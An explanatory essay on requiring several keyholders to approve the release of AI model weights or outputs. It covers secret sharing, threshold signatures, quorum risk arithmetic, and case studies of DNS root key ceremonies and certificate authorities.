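# Splitting the authority to release AI model weights and high-stakes outputs among several keyholders

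## Keys, quorums and the release of a model

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces. They are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone with a copy can run the model, alter it and pass it on. An AI developer therefore has to decide which of its staff can read those files and who can approve a release, whether it is a download, a paid service or a single output from the model. If one person can do either alone, that person is a single point of failure, because a bribe, a threat, a stolen password or an honest misjudgement is enough to cause a leak or a bad release.

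The usual safeguard for something valuable is to require several people to act together. Cryptography can make this rule much harder to get around, because a key can be designed to be useless until enough people take part. A keyholder is a person or organisation whose participation counts. The quorum, written k-of-n, is the rule that any k of the n keyholders can act, but fewer cannot.

A quorum can fail in two ways. Its power may be misused, either because enough keyholders collude or because an intruder takes over enough of their keys. It may also suffer a lockout, in which nobody can act because holders have lost too many keys or cannot be reached when needed. For a fixed number of holders, increasing protection against misuse makes lockout more likely, so much of the design work is deciding how much of each risk to accept.

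### What counts as a release

People use the word "release" for several acts that differ a good deal in how far anyone can take them back. In its broad sense it covers any step that puts weights, access to a model or a particular output in the hands of people who did not have it. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, break an access decision into three parts: which aspect of the model the developer shares, what the recipient may do with it (query it, inspect it, retrain it), and which group receives it. On that pattern at least five acts are worth keeping apart:

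- Opening the weights to the public. Copies spread across the world, and nobody can call them back.
- Moving a copy of the weights to a partner, such as a cloud company. A contract can oblige the partner to delete the copy later, but the developer has no sure way of checking that no other copy remains.
- Serving the model through an interface, so that customers send in text and receive text while the weights stay on the developer's machines. The developer can switch the service off.
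- Admitting named customers to a model that others cannot use. The developer can withdraw each customer's access.
- Publishing one output, for example a software flaw or an attack on a cipher. Readers cannot unlearn it, although the harm may shrink once engineers have repaired the flaw.

Even reversible decisions can have lasting effects. When a developer closes an interface, customers keep every answer they have received, and Kembery and colleagues note that access to one component of a model may let users extract information about another. Still, a developer who notices that opening an interface was a mistake can close it and limit the damage, whereas the damage from releasing weights publicly can continue indefinitely because the release cannot be reversed. A slow and demanding quorum is therefore easier to justify for releasing the weights than for giving one more customer access to the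 interface.

### Dividing a secret

The basic method dates from Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979), which begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock their documents in a cabinet that any six of them, but no fewer, can open. The smallest solution with ordinary padlocks takes 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

Shamir's replacement for the padlocks uses the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The person who sets up the scheme, called the dealer, picks a random slope, say 3, and writes down the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means dividing by 11 and keeping only the remainder. So f(1) is 10, f(2) is 13, which leaves 2, and f(3) is 16, which leaves 5. Each person receives one of these three results as a share,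 together with its value of x.

Two people can recover the secret by combining the shares 10 and 2. These shares are one step apart on the line and differ by −8, which equals 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3. One step back from 10 gives the secret, 7. The shares 10 and 5 are two steps apart and differ by −5, which equals 6 modulo 11, so they also give a slope of 3 and a secret of 7. The shares 2 and 5 give the same result. Someone who holds only the 10 learns nothing about the secret, because each of the eleven possible secrets fits that share with exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random. For example, a secret of 4 would fit with a slope of 6, and a secret of 9 with a slope of 1.

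For a larger quorum, the dealer replaces the line with a curve, f(x) = s + a₁x + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ modulo a prime p, where s is the secret, the other coefficients are random, and p is larger than both the secret and the number of shares. Any k points determine the curve, but k − 1 points give no information about s, so no amount of computing power helps an attacker who holds too few shares.

The dealer can also renew the shares without changing the secret, by drawing a new line through it. With f(x) = 7 + 5x, the three shares become 1, 6 and 0. A thief who stole the old 10 from one holder and later the new 6 from another would compute 3 instead of 7. *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019), a report for NIST, the US standards institute, points out that renewal works only if the holders erase their old shares.

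Each share is as large as the secret, so splitting the weights of a large model directly would waste storage. It is more practical to encrypt the weights with a short key, keep the encrypted files in ordinary storage, and split the key among the keyholders.

### Using a key that several people control

Dividing a key into shares protects it while it is not in use. The simplest way to use the key is to rebuild it from k shares. Shamir imagined a cheque-signing machine that accepts the magnetic cards of any three executives, generates a temporary copy of the company's key, signs the cheque and later destroys the copy. He reasoned that the machine doesn't need protection against inspection because it stores no secret. This holds only if the machine works as designed. An altered machine can keep the copy after a single session, and anyone who obtains that copy can sign without the quorum.

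Threshold signing and threshold decryption use a split key without rebuilding it. Each holder computes a partial result with their own share, and a combiner merges the partial results into a finished signature or a readable message. Brandão and colleagues illustrate this with RSA, a common method in which the signature on a message m is mᵈ modulo N, where d is the secret key and N is a public number. The dealer splits d into three parts that add up to d modulo φ(N), which the dealer keeps secret. Each holder raises m to the power of one part. Multiplying the three results gives mᵈ, because exponents add when powers multiply.

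In a toy example, N = 33, φ(N) = 20 and d = 7. The dealer gives the three holders the shares 2, 9 and 16, which sum to 27, or 7 modulo 20. To sign the message 2, the holders compute 4, 17 and 31. Their product modulo 33 is 29, the same as 2⁷ modulo 33, and no holder has seen the 7. This version needs all three holders, so any one of them can block a signature by not responding. Versions that need only k of n holders require more complex mathematics.

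A dealer who creates the key still knows all of it. Barbaraci, Schmid and colleagues (2025) describe the alternative in *Thetacrypt*, where the holders generate the key jointly. They consider it more secure, though arguably more complex. Standards for threshold schemes are still being developed. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) sets out separate categories for signing and decryption. By mid-October 2026, NIST had collected 60 preliminary write-ups but had not yet confirmed deadlines for full submissions.

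In a multi-signature arrangement, each holder has a complete key rather than a share of one, and whoever receives an order checks that it carries enough valid signatures. This helps accountability because the record can show who signed, whereas an RSA signature made from shares looks like any other RSA signature and does not reveal which holders took part. The rule can also specify which groups must sign, as well as how many signatures are needed. Brandão and colleagues give the example of an order that is valid only with one signature from each of three groups with different roles. An AI developer could similarly require one signature from its security staff, one from its safety staff and one from outside the company.

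Finally, an organisation can rely on software alone. A program waits for two authorised people to approve an action, then carries it out with a password or key that the program itself can use. This dual authorization is inexpensive and quick, and it stops mistakes and casual misuse. It does not stop an administrator who can change the program or reach the files by another route, so a review of any approval rule inside an AI laboratory should check whether anyone can do either.

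### Devices and ceremonies

All of these arrangements involve keys or shares that should be stored somewhere more secure than an office laptop. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores a key and uses it, for example to sign documents, without revealing it. Many HSMs erase their keys if sensors detect someone opening the case. Organisations can often configure an HSM to require several operators' smart cards, so that it enforces a quorum even though it holds the whole key. An HSM protects against theft of the key but not against bad instructions, since it will sign whatever a valid quorum submits. An organisation can also use several HSMs as the separate parties of a threshold scheme, preferably from different vendors so that a flaw in one product exposes only one share.

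A key ceremony is a witnessed and recorded session in which people create or use an important key by following a written script line by line. Typically they identify themselves, check the seals on the equipment, start a computer that has no network connection, generate the key or insert their cards, and read out a short fingerprint of the result so that everyone present can compare it. Then they lock the equipment away and sign the log. The ceremony is deliberately slow because it has to produce evidence of what the participants did. A mathematical proof can show that two of three shares recover a secret, but not that the dealer kept no copy on the day. For that, outsiders depend on witnesses, recordings and a script that they can compare with what happened.

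### Choosing the quorum

Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a 5% chance of failing over some period, independently of the others. For misuse, a holder fails by turning dishonest or losing control of the key to an attacker, and misuse succeeds when at least k holders fail. For lockout, a holder fails by losing the key or being out of reach, and lockout follows when more than n − k holders fail. For 2-of-3, the chance of misuse is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.73%. The same method gives the other rows. The last column adds an event that defeats every holder at once.

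| Quorum | Misuse | Lockout | Misuse with a 1% chance of a shared event |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 5% | 5% | 6.0% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% | 1.0% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 0.73% | 1.7% |
| 3-of-7 | 0.38% | 0.0006% | 1.4% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.0006% | 0.38% | 1.0% |

Requiring every keyholder to approve gives excellent protection against misuse but carries about a one-in-seven chance of lockout. An association of cryptographers lost the result of its own 2025 election this way. With a 3-of-7 quorum, three holders are enough for misuse and losing five keys causes lockout; with 5-of-7, those numbers are reversed. The DNS root, the top of the internet's naming system, uses both quorums for different tasks. Adding keyholders does not by itself make a scheme safer. Going from 3-of-3 to 3-of-7 multiplies the chance of misuse by thirty, because an attacker still needs only three people but can choose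 them from seven.

The right choice depends on how much harm each kind of failure does. *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (Ray and Saraswathi, 2025) calculates the best threshold for the owner of a Bitcoin wallet worth V. Let τ be the fraction of keys required, k/n, p the chance that the owner can gather enough keys and q the chance that a thief can. The owner loses everything if locked out. If both can open the wallet, Ray and Saraswathi assume an even chance that the thief gets there first. The expected loss is then V(1 − p) + ½Vpq. With p = 1 − aτ²/2 and q = 1 − bτ²/2, where a and b set how fast each side's chances fall as the threshold rises, the best threshold is τ = √((b − a)/ab). For a = 1 and b = 2.5 this gives 0.77, which is closer to 3-of-4 than to the customary 2-of-3. Ray and Saraswathi conclude that owners should calculate the quorum rather than adopt a convention. They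 also find that lowering the threshold after a set delay can help, because owners lose keys over time.

The model treats quorums with the same ratio as equivalent, which is a weakness for small groups. At a 5% failure rate, 4-of-6 has a 0.009% chance of misuse and a 0.22% chance of lockout, both lower than for 2-of-3. The model also treats theft and lockout as equally bad, which is suitable when the keys protect money. For an AI developer, a leak of the weights is permanent, while a lockout may only delay a launch by some weeks and require an embarrassing new key ceremony. This is a reason to require a higher quorum for releasing weights than a wallet owner would choose.

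Keyholders also need not count equally. *Asynchronous Authentication* (2023) covers a mixed case in which regular keys each have a 1% chance of loss and a 1% chance of leaking, while a few others each have a 30% chance of loss but never leak. The best rule in that case accepts a majority of the regular keys or any one of the keys that cannot leak. An organisation can also keep a means of recovery in case of lockout, but it would have to guard that too. Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State (2026), in *SoK*, compared 77 published key-recovery systems and found that measures that make recovery easier also create opportunities for abuse.

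The figures in the misuse and lockout columns assume that holders fail independently. Real keyholders may share an employer, a model of HSM or a piece of software, so one event can defeat several of them, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If there is a 1% chance of an event that defeats every holder, the chance of misuse becomes 0.01 plus 0.99 times the earlier figure, or about 1.4% for 3-of-7 and 1.0% for 5-of-7. Moving from 3-of-7 to 5-of-7 then cuts the risk by about a quarter, compared with a factor of about 600 when holders are independent, and adding more holders cannot bring it below 1%. The same applies to lockout if one event, such as a faulty update, can destroy every share.

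Nuclear safety engineers use the same all-or-nothing simplification, which they call the beta-factor model. A handbook from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts it where data are scarce, but the agency's own plant models also count events that disable only some of a group. Counting partial failures improves the outlook for keyholders, since an event that corrupts three of seven holders defeats a 3-of-7 quorum but not a 5-of-7 quorum. The nuclear record also suggests that separation helps. In a preliminary review of 341 common-cause events between 1989 and 2021, the NRC found that only about a tenth involved similar components in different reactor units. But components that differ in some ways can still fail together. At the Sequoyah plant in 1998, the packing failed on both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven pumps of one system, although the pumps had different sources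 of power. Two brands of HSM that run the same software library would share a similar risk. Once a quorum is reasonably large, money is better spent on making the holders different from one another than on adding more of them.

### Signing and decrypting

How much a quorum can protect depends heavily on what its key does. A signing key authorises statements, for instance that a software update is genuine or that a model may go into service, and the quorum must approve each one. If the holders approve something they should not have, those who rely on the signatures can often reject it afterwards and stop trusting the key. A decryption key opens a secret. Threshold decryption keeps the key from appearing in one place, but after k holders have decrypted the weights, readable files exist on some machine, and anyone with access to it can copy them without asking a keyholder.

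Losing a signing key also has different consequences from losing a decryption key. Becerra Sanchez and colleagues distinguish systems that restore the original secret from systems that restore control by other means, such as a new key. A developer that loses a signing key can usually create another and tell everyone to trust it. But a new decryption key can't decrypt weights encrypted under the old one, so the developer needs either the original key or another copy of the weights.

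Keyholders also have different motives in the two uses. In *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing*, Desmedt and Slinko (2019) start from a result by Halpern and Teague about secrets that are worth more when fewer people know them, such as a treasure map. Suppose exactly k − 1 holders reveal their shares to the whole group. A holder who withheld a share can add it to the others and read the map, but those who revealed theirs cannot. Under the result's assumptions, withholding a share never does worse than revealing it, so self-interested holders all withhold theirs and nobody can read the map. A combiner whom everyone trusts can solve this problem. Desmedt and Slinko contrast this case with joint approvals such as a company's signature, where holders act more like a panel of experts and refusing may be the right decision. Rival companies that shared the key to a valuable model would have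 reason to withhold their shares, as the holders of the treasure map do.

Requiring signatures works only on machines that check for them. A developer can set its servers to load a model only with a signed approval, which gives a quorum control over serving the model or admitting a customer. But someone who steals a copy of the weights can run it on machines that don't make this check. Encryption protects against such theft only while the weights stay encrypted, and a model in daily use normally has its weights decrypted in the memory of many servers at once.

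## The DNS root key and its public signing ceremonies

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use to reach one another. A single key at the top of the system protects it against forged answers. Since 2010, the people responsible for that key have used it in scripted sessions with outside keyholders present, and they publish the recordings, logs and scripts. Session 62 took place in August 2026, so these materials form a long record of how a quorum works in ordinary use and what happens when something breaks.

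### What the root key signs

DNS names form a hierarchy. The root zone lists the servers for each top-level domain, such as .org, and the .org zone lists the servers for example.org. A program called a resolver, usually run by an internet provider or an employer, follows this chain for the user. The original DNS had no strong way to check that an answer was genuine, so an attacker who got a resolver to accept a false reply could send its users to the wrong machine.

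DNSSEC, a set of security extensions to the DNS, lets a resolver detect such forgeries. The operator of each zone signs its records with a private key and publishes the matching public key. The operator of the parent zone publishes and signs a fingerprint of that public key. To check an address for example.org, a resolver verifies the signature on it with the example.org key, compares that key with the fingerprint in the .org zone, verifies the signature on the fingerprint with the .org key, and continues up to the root. The root has no parent, so every resolver that makes these checks needs its own copy of the root's public key, called the trust anchor.

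The root zone has two keys. The key signing key (KSK), or root key, signs only the list of the zone's public keys. The zone signing key appears on that list and signs everything else in the zone, including the fingerprints for the top-level domains. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), a function of the non-profit ICANN, manages the root key. Verisign, the American company that produces and distributes the root zone file, holds the zone signing key.

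Duane Wessels of Verisign explains in CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) why the root zone has two keys. Verisign has to sign whenever any data in the zone changes, so it needs its key, the zone signing key, at hand. The root key has to sign only when the list of keys changes, so it can stay locked away between sessions. Verisign also replaces the zone signing key every three months with little trouble, but replacing the root key is much harder because every resolver that checks signatures must first update its trust anchor. Giving the keys to different organisations adds a separation of duties. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) bars anyone with a role in controlling one key from having a role in controlling the other.

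The division also limits what the quorum can protect. The quorum decides only which key can sign the root zone and for how long. While Verisign's key is on a signed list, Verisign can sign any contents for the zone, and no outside keyholder reviews them. A thief who stole the zone signing key could forge root records without corrupting any keyholder at IANA, until the root key's signatures on that key expired.

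### Seven people and two safes

IANA keeps the root key at two facilities, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. It does not use threshold signing. Each hardware security module contains the whole key and will use it only after people have inserted three of seven smartcards. The modules and the cards are in separate safes inside a guarded room, and reaching them takes at least seven people:

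- A ceremony administrator and an internal witness, who must enter the safe room together.
- One of two controllers for the safe that contains the modules, and one of two for the safe that contains the smartcards.
- Three of seven crypto officers, who open deposit boxes inside the second safe and take out the cards.

The crypto officers are members of the wider internet community. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), they must come from separate organisations with no affiliation to Verisign, ICANN or the ICANN affiliate that runs IANA. Each officer carries an ordinary metal key that opens a deposit box at the facility, and the smartcard inside never leaves the building. All the cards have the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in the policy, so the protection comes from the locks and the people around the cards.

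IANA also stores encrypted backups of the root key at both sites. A second group of seven outsiders, the recovery key shareholders, holds shares of the key that decrypts these backups, and any five of them can rebuild that key. For the newer make of module, crypto officers may also supply the shares. Every year each shareholder must prove they still have theirs.

Officers have to travel to a ceremony four times a year, and a 3-of-7 quorum lets it go ahead even if four of them fall ill or miss a flight. A higher threshold makes sense for recovery, which should almost never happen and rebuilds a secret that protects every backup.

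### From request to signature

A month or two before a ceremony, Verisign sends IANA a file containing the public keys it wants signed for the next calendar quarter. The file divides the quarter into nine slots of about ten days, each with its own list of keys and start and expiry dates. In the example Wessels reproduces, each signature lasts 21 days and a new one begins every ten days, so missing a switch to the next signature would not immediately leave the root without a valid one.

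At the ceremony, the participants take the equipment out of the safes and start a laptop from a read-only disc. They connect it to a module, which the crypto officers activate with their cards. The administrator plugs in a USB stick with Verisign's file, and the signing program displays the dates, the keys' identifying numbers, and a 32-word fingerprint of the file. One fingerprint began "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur". A Verisign representative, whose identity and employment the participants have checked, reads out the words from Verisign's own copy while everyone else compares them with the screen. If they match, the administrator tells the program to sign. IANA sends the signatures to Verisign, usually the next day.

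Access and checking take up almost all of the session. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) records that the ceremony began at 1 p.m. on 12 August in El Segundo. The hardware module's log dates from 2:12 p.m., and the four signing logs date from between 3:01 and 3:17 p.m. IANA published these logs, the script, a copy of the script annotated during the session, footage from three cameras, and the laptop's operating system with a fingerprint for checking it. External auditors attend the ceremonies, and IANA's *DNSSEC Information* page links to independent audit reports on its controls.

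IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* says the officers' job includes bringing the box key, witnessing the ceremony, and reporting back to the community. They can do this well because what they approve is small and easy to verify. A participant can confirm on the spot that the file came from Verisign and that the dates are as expected. Participants don't have to judge whether signing the list is wise, which is the harder question in a decision to release an AI model.

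### The one-in-a-million claim

IANA designed its combinations of people so that the probability of finding a colluding group is below one in a million if 5% of trusted people are dishonest. For the crypto officers alone, the chance that at least three of seven are dishonest is 0.38%, or about one in 266, as the previous section's table showed. The one-in-a-million figure therefore also depends on the other people who guard the rooms and the safes.

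The table below works through the combinations, assuming that each person is dishonest with a probability of 5%, independently of the rest.

| Who must collude | Chance |
|---|---|
| Three of seven crypto officers | 1 in 266 |
| The same, plus one of two controllers for each safe | 1 in 28,000 |
| The same, plus the only administrator and the only witness | 1 in 11 million |
| The same, but with four administrators and four witnesses to choose from | 1 in 810,000 |
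| Five of seven recovery shareholders | 1 in 166,000 |
| The same, plus the administrator, the witness and one of two controllers for the safe with the backups | 1 in 680 million |

With a single administrator and a single witness, the chance for one facility is 0.00376 × 0.0975² × 0.05², or about nine in 100 million, which is well within IANA's limit. The practice statement requires one person from each of these roles but does not give the number of people who hold them, and an attacker with several to choose from has better odds. The chance is about 0.7 in a million with three administrators and three witnesses, and 1.2 in a million with four of each. Counting both facilities roughly doubles the risk, because an attacker needs to succeed at only one.

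The assumption of independence is a bigger weakness. The crypto officers come from separate organisations, but the administrator, the witness and the safe controllers work on ICANN's side. A court order, a corrupt manager or an intruder in ICANN's systems might affect all of them together. If such an event had a 1% chance of happening, an attacker who benefited from it would need only the officers, and the overall chance would be at least 0.01 × 0.00376, or about 38 in a million.

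Even that may be too generous, since the smartcards are in ICANN's building and their PIN is public. Staff acting together could try to force the deposit boxes open without the officers' keys. The main obstacle would be the likelihood of detection, through the cameras, the sealed and numbered bags around the equipment, or the next ceremony, when officers would find their boxes damaged. IANA's policy describes "undetected" theft or unauthorised use as completely unacceptable, and the design is strongest at detection. The officers are a real barrier to outsiders or a few dishonest employees, but their role against ICANN as a whole is mainly to detect misuse.

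The 5% figure is an assumption. It covers only dishonesty, not a flaw in the signing program, which every honest participant would be running on the same laptop. Publishing the operating system lets outsiders look for such a flaw, but that helps only if some of them do.

### Faults on record

In the best-known failure, staff doing maintenance on 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, found that one of the safes would not open. IANA postponed the ceremony, a locksmith drilled into the safe, and the participants met on 16 February instead. The spare crypto officers could not help because they all depended on the same safe. The signatures were for the quarter beginning on 1 April, so the short delay still left enough time. Maintenance of the safes now has a public record too. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) shows that staff serviced each safe before the April 2026 ceremony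 in Culpeper, in a separate session with its own script and recordings.

A few weeks after the safe failed, the COVID-19 pandemic kept the officers from travelling. IANA's policy normally forbids signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead. On 7 April 2020 IANA added a disaster exception, which allows it to sign further ahead if there is reasonable concern about holding later ceremonies and Verisign consents. In November IANA also wrote into the policy that executives of both organisations must approve, and that IANA must keep the extra signatures itself until they come within the 180-day limit.

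IANA used the exception on 23 April, when a small group of staff in El Segundo signed enough material for three quarters. The crypto officers had sent their deposit-box keys to the staff and followed the session by video. This kept the root running, but it also gave several officers' keys to the organisation they are there to check. During that session, the officers could check IANA only by watching the video and objecting if they saw a problem. In-person ceremonies did not resume until 2022, according to *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026).

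The next problem came from a supplier. On 27 April 2023 IANA generated a new root key, KSK-2023, but the hardware modules protecting it had reached the end of the manufacturer's support. Wessels and Arends explain that the key would have outlived the modules' supported life. IANA abandoned it, moved to modules from a different vendor, and generated a replacement, KSK-2024, on 26 April 2024. Keeping redundant modules at two sites didn't help, because support ended for the whole product line. No user noticed, since the abandoned key had never signed anything, but changing supplier delayed the new key by a year.

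The safe, the pandemic and the obsolete modules all threatened lockout, and none involved a dishonest keyholder. All three were common-cause failures, and nobody could have predicted them by calculating how many officers might be dishonest or absent.

Small departures from the script are routine. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremony scheduling* page attributes them to errors in the script and missteps in following it, among other causes. A crypto officer writing for LACNIC (2025), the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, reported that the April 2025 ceremony was the first in two years without any exception. Frequent exceptions are not alarming in themselves, because a script with many detailed steps will contain mistakes, and the participants record their departures from it where outsiders can see them. But because exceptions are so common, auditors have to look at what each one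 was and whether it weakened a control, rather than judge a ceremony by whether participants followed the script exactly.

### Replacing the root key

A root key is nominally meant to be used for five years, according to APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026), but the first two were used for longer. The first signed from July 2010 to October 2018, and its successor, KSK-2017, signed for exactly eight years after that. The delay comes from the trust anchors, the keys that resolvers use as a starting point for checking signatures. Resolvers get Verisign's new zone signing keys from a list signed with the root key, but when IANA changes the root key itself, resolver operators all over the world need a new trust anchor, and IANA has no way to install it for them.

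Most resolvers can update automatically. IANA publishes the new public key in the root zone, on a list signed with the old key. If a resolver continues to find and verify the new key there for 30 days, it adds the key to its trust anchors. The waiting period makes it harder for someone who briefly misuses the old key to get resolvers to trust a false replacement. Some machines still miss the change, for example because their software cannot write to the file where it stores the keys, or because the manufacturer built in the old key and never issued an update.

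ICANN and Verisign planned to replace the root key for the first time in October 2017, but postponed the change for a year because they had difficulty seeing which machines were ready. In the months before the planned date, they had begun to study signals in which some resolvers report the root keys they trust. The reports came from a small group and were contradictory. Some listed keys that IANA had never used, and some addresses seemed to have the new key on one occasion and only the old one on another. The organisations investigated and contacted software developers and operators who had not updated. After the replacement, ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported minimal disruption and no sign that a significant number of users had suffered lasting problems. APNIC Labs noted that ICANN had heard of only two internet providers with outages that the change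 might have caused.

IANA had meant to replace the key every three years after that, but the pandemic and the loss of KSK-2023 intervened. The second replacement followed this timetable, most of which comes from IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 April 2024 | IANA generates KSK-2024 |
| 11 January 2025 | KSK-2024 appears in the root zone |
| 10 February 2025 | Resolvers that update automatically should begin to trust it |
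| 11 October 2026 | KSK-2024 takes over signing from KSK-2017 |
| 11 January 2027 | IANA plans to revoke KSK-2017 |
| 22 March 2027 | IANA plans to remove KSK-2017 from the root zone |

At the August 2026 ceremony, the keyholders signed four alternative sets of key lists for the last quarter of the year in case the switch went wrong. One set was for moving to the new key, one for returning to the old key after the switch, one for postponing the switch, and one for continuing without the new key. If many resolvers had failed, the operators could have used the existing signatures to return to the old key without first flying three officers to California.

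They did not need the fallback. On 15 October ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a summary by the Japanese domain registry JPRS. *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, in the German newsletter Domain Brief, found no major outages in the first days. Google's and Cloudflare's public resolvers verified the root correctly. The newsletter did find individual faults. An administrator reported that mail servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older could no longer look up signed domains, which left messages undelivered, and the owner of an ASUS router found that its firmware recognised only the old key.

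Neither the JPRS summary nor the Domain Brief report gives a count of users who lost service. The best measurements date from before the switch. Wessels and Arends found that more than 95% of the resolvers that send signals trusted the new key about 500 days after its publication, and that adoption had followed almost the same path as for the previous key. This figure cannot be converted into a share of users who lost service in October, because one resolver may serve a single laptop and another a whole country. APNIC Labs had cautioned after the 2018 change that the signals are a poor guide to the effect on users. Domain Brief also noted that resolvers could keep the old list for up to two days, so failures may have appeared late. The evidence supports a smooth change with scattered local failures, but not a precise figure for the harm.

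### The cost in time

A ceremony takes an afternoon or most of a day, but arranging one takes months. IANA announced the February 2026 ceremony in August 2025, almost six months ahead, and reserved the day after it as a backup (Foley, 2025, *KSK Ceremony 60*). At least three officers must attend, and four did in April 2025. IANA's own standard is to be able to hold an unscheduled ceremony with 30 days' notice.

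The DNS can tolerate such a delay because IANA and Verisign know months ahead what they will have to sign. Each quarter needs nine lists of keys, and Verisign can generate the keys before anyone travels. The 2026 ceremonies took place seven to nine weeks before the quarters they covered. If a safe stays shut for several days, that only uses up some of this margin.

Urgent changes to the root zone don't need a crypto officer, because Verisign signs the zone with its own key. If the operator of a top-level domain can't produce valid signatures, users may lose access to every site under that domain. IANA commits to completing an emergency removal of the domain's key fingerprint within 48 hours in that case. The slow quorum is tolerable partly because the designers kept it out of daily operations.

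If the keyholders sign in August for use in December, they cannot easily withdraw their approval if circumstances change in November. IANA limits the damage by making each signature valid for at most 21 days and by capping how far into the future it can expire. The arrangement is also weakest when an unexpected event requires the root key. If a thief stole the zone signing key and no signed replacement was ready, the keyholders would have to hold a special ceremony, and 30 days would be a long time to wait.

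A sudden loss of the root key would be worse. The automatic update works only because the old key signs the list that introduces the new one. If every copy of the old key were destroyed, IANA could generate another in a single ceremony, but operators and software makers would have to install it by other means. IANA's present plan reduces this danger by keeping each new key in the root zone for about two years before it takes over, so that resolvers already trust a spare. But IANA generates the next key only after a change is complete, so there will be no spare for a time after the old key is revoked in January 2027. Domain Brief reports that ICANN intends to generate the next key in 2027 and retire the present type in 2029. That replacement will change the signature method from RSA to the newer ECDSA, under ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026).

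An AI developer could copy the advance approvals for some decisions. It usually knows weeks ahead that it hopes to launch a model, and its keyholders could approve a possible withdrawal at the same session as the launch, much as the crypto officers signed a fallback to the old root key. They could not sensibly approve the launch before the safety tests were finished, because they would need to judge the results. Decisions about releasing a dangerous output are even harder to schedule, since nobody knows what a model will find or how soon others will find it too.

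## Certificate authorities and the DigiNotar breach

DNSSEC can confirm that an address for example.org is genuine, but it can't confirm that the machine answering there belongs to the site's owner, because someone may have diverted the traffic on the way. Browsers use certificates to check this. A certificate is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that a particular public key belongs to whoever controls a particular domain name. When a browser opens a secure page, the site presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The authority vouches only for control of the name, so a fraudster who registers a domain can get a certificate for it as easily as a bank can.

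The DNS has one root key, whereas each browser maker keeps a list of authorities and trusts all of their root keys. With few exceptions, any authority on the list can sign a certificate for any website. For a site owner, this is a quorum of one, since an impostor needs only one corrupt or careless authority. In 2011 an intruder used the keys of DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, to create false certificates for Google, and someone then used one of them against people in Iran.

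### Offline roots and online intermediates

Let's Encrypt, an authority run by the non-profit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), frequently issues ten million certificates a day (ISRG, 2025). That is about 116 a second, too many for a committee to approve one by one. A root key that signed them all would also have to stay online, and if a thief copied it, browser makers would have to get a new list of trusted keys onto every device.

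Authorities handle this with two levels of key. The root key signs certificates for a few intermediate keys, which sign the certificates for websites, much as IANA's root key approves the key that Verisign uses every day. The root key sits in a hardware security module with no network connection, and staff may not touch it for months or years. The intermediate keys sit in modules attached to servers that sign automatically. If someone misuses an intermediate key, the authority can revoke it and sign a replacement with the root, and browsers don't need a new root key. Let's Encrypt keeps four intermediate keys in rotation, so each signs about 2.5 million certificates on a busy day.

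### The minimum rules

The industry's minimum standard is the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*. The forum is a voluntary body of authorities and browser makers, and its rules bind an authority because browser makers can drop it from their lists. Version 2.2.8, which took effect in June 2026, sets these requirements for the use of keys:

| Task | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Creating a root key | Several people in trusted roles, none of whom knows the whole secret; a written script; an auditor present or a video of the whole process; an auditor's report |
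| Creating an intermediate key for the authority's own use | Several people, as above; the forum only recommends the script and the auditor or video |
| Storing, backing up or recovering either key | At least two trusted people in a secured place |
| Signing a certificate with a root key | A deliberate, direct command from an authorised person |
| Signing a certificate with an intermediate key | Automatic signing permitted; accounts that can directly cause it need more than a password |

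The requirements protect a key more strongly when an authority creates it than when the authority uses it. Signing with a root key requires only one authorised person. The requirements also have headings for control of a key by n out of m people and for activating and deactivating keys, but the forum has left those sections blank. Each authority sets its own rules for them in a published practice statement, and auditors check whether it followed those rules.

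The forum sets no limit on how many people may qualify for a two-person task. At the 5% rate of dishonesty assumed for the DNS keyholders, the chance that two named people are both dishonest is 0.25%, but if any two of ten employees can do the task, the chance that at least two of the ten are dishonest is 8.6%. The forum also doesn't require any of them to come from outside the company, whereas IANA's crypto officers are outsiders.

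### A root ceremony in Utah

Let's Encrypt created its latest root keys on 3 September 2025, after unusually open preparation. In *Preview of Let's Encrypt's upcoming Root Ceremony*, published on 18 July, Gable (2025) shared drafts of every certificate the ceremony would produce and asked other authorities and browser makers to look for mistakes. An engineer from a Hungarian authority asked about one optional field, and Gable explained why Let's Encrypt had left it out.

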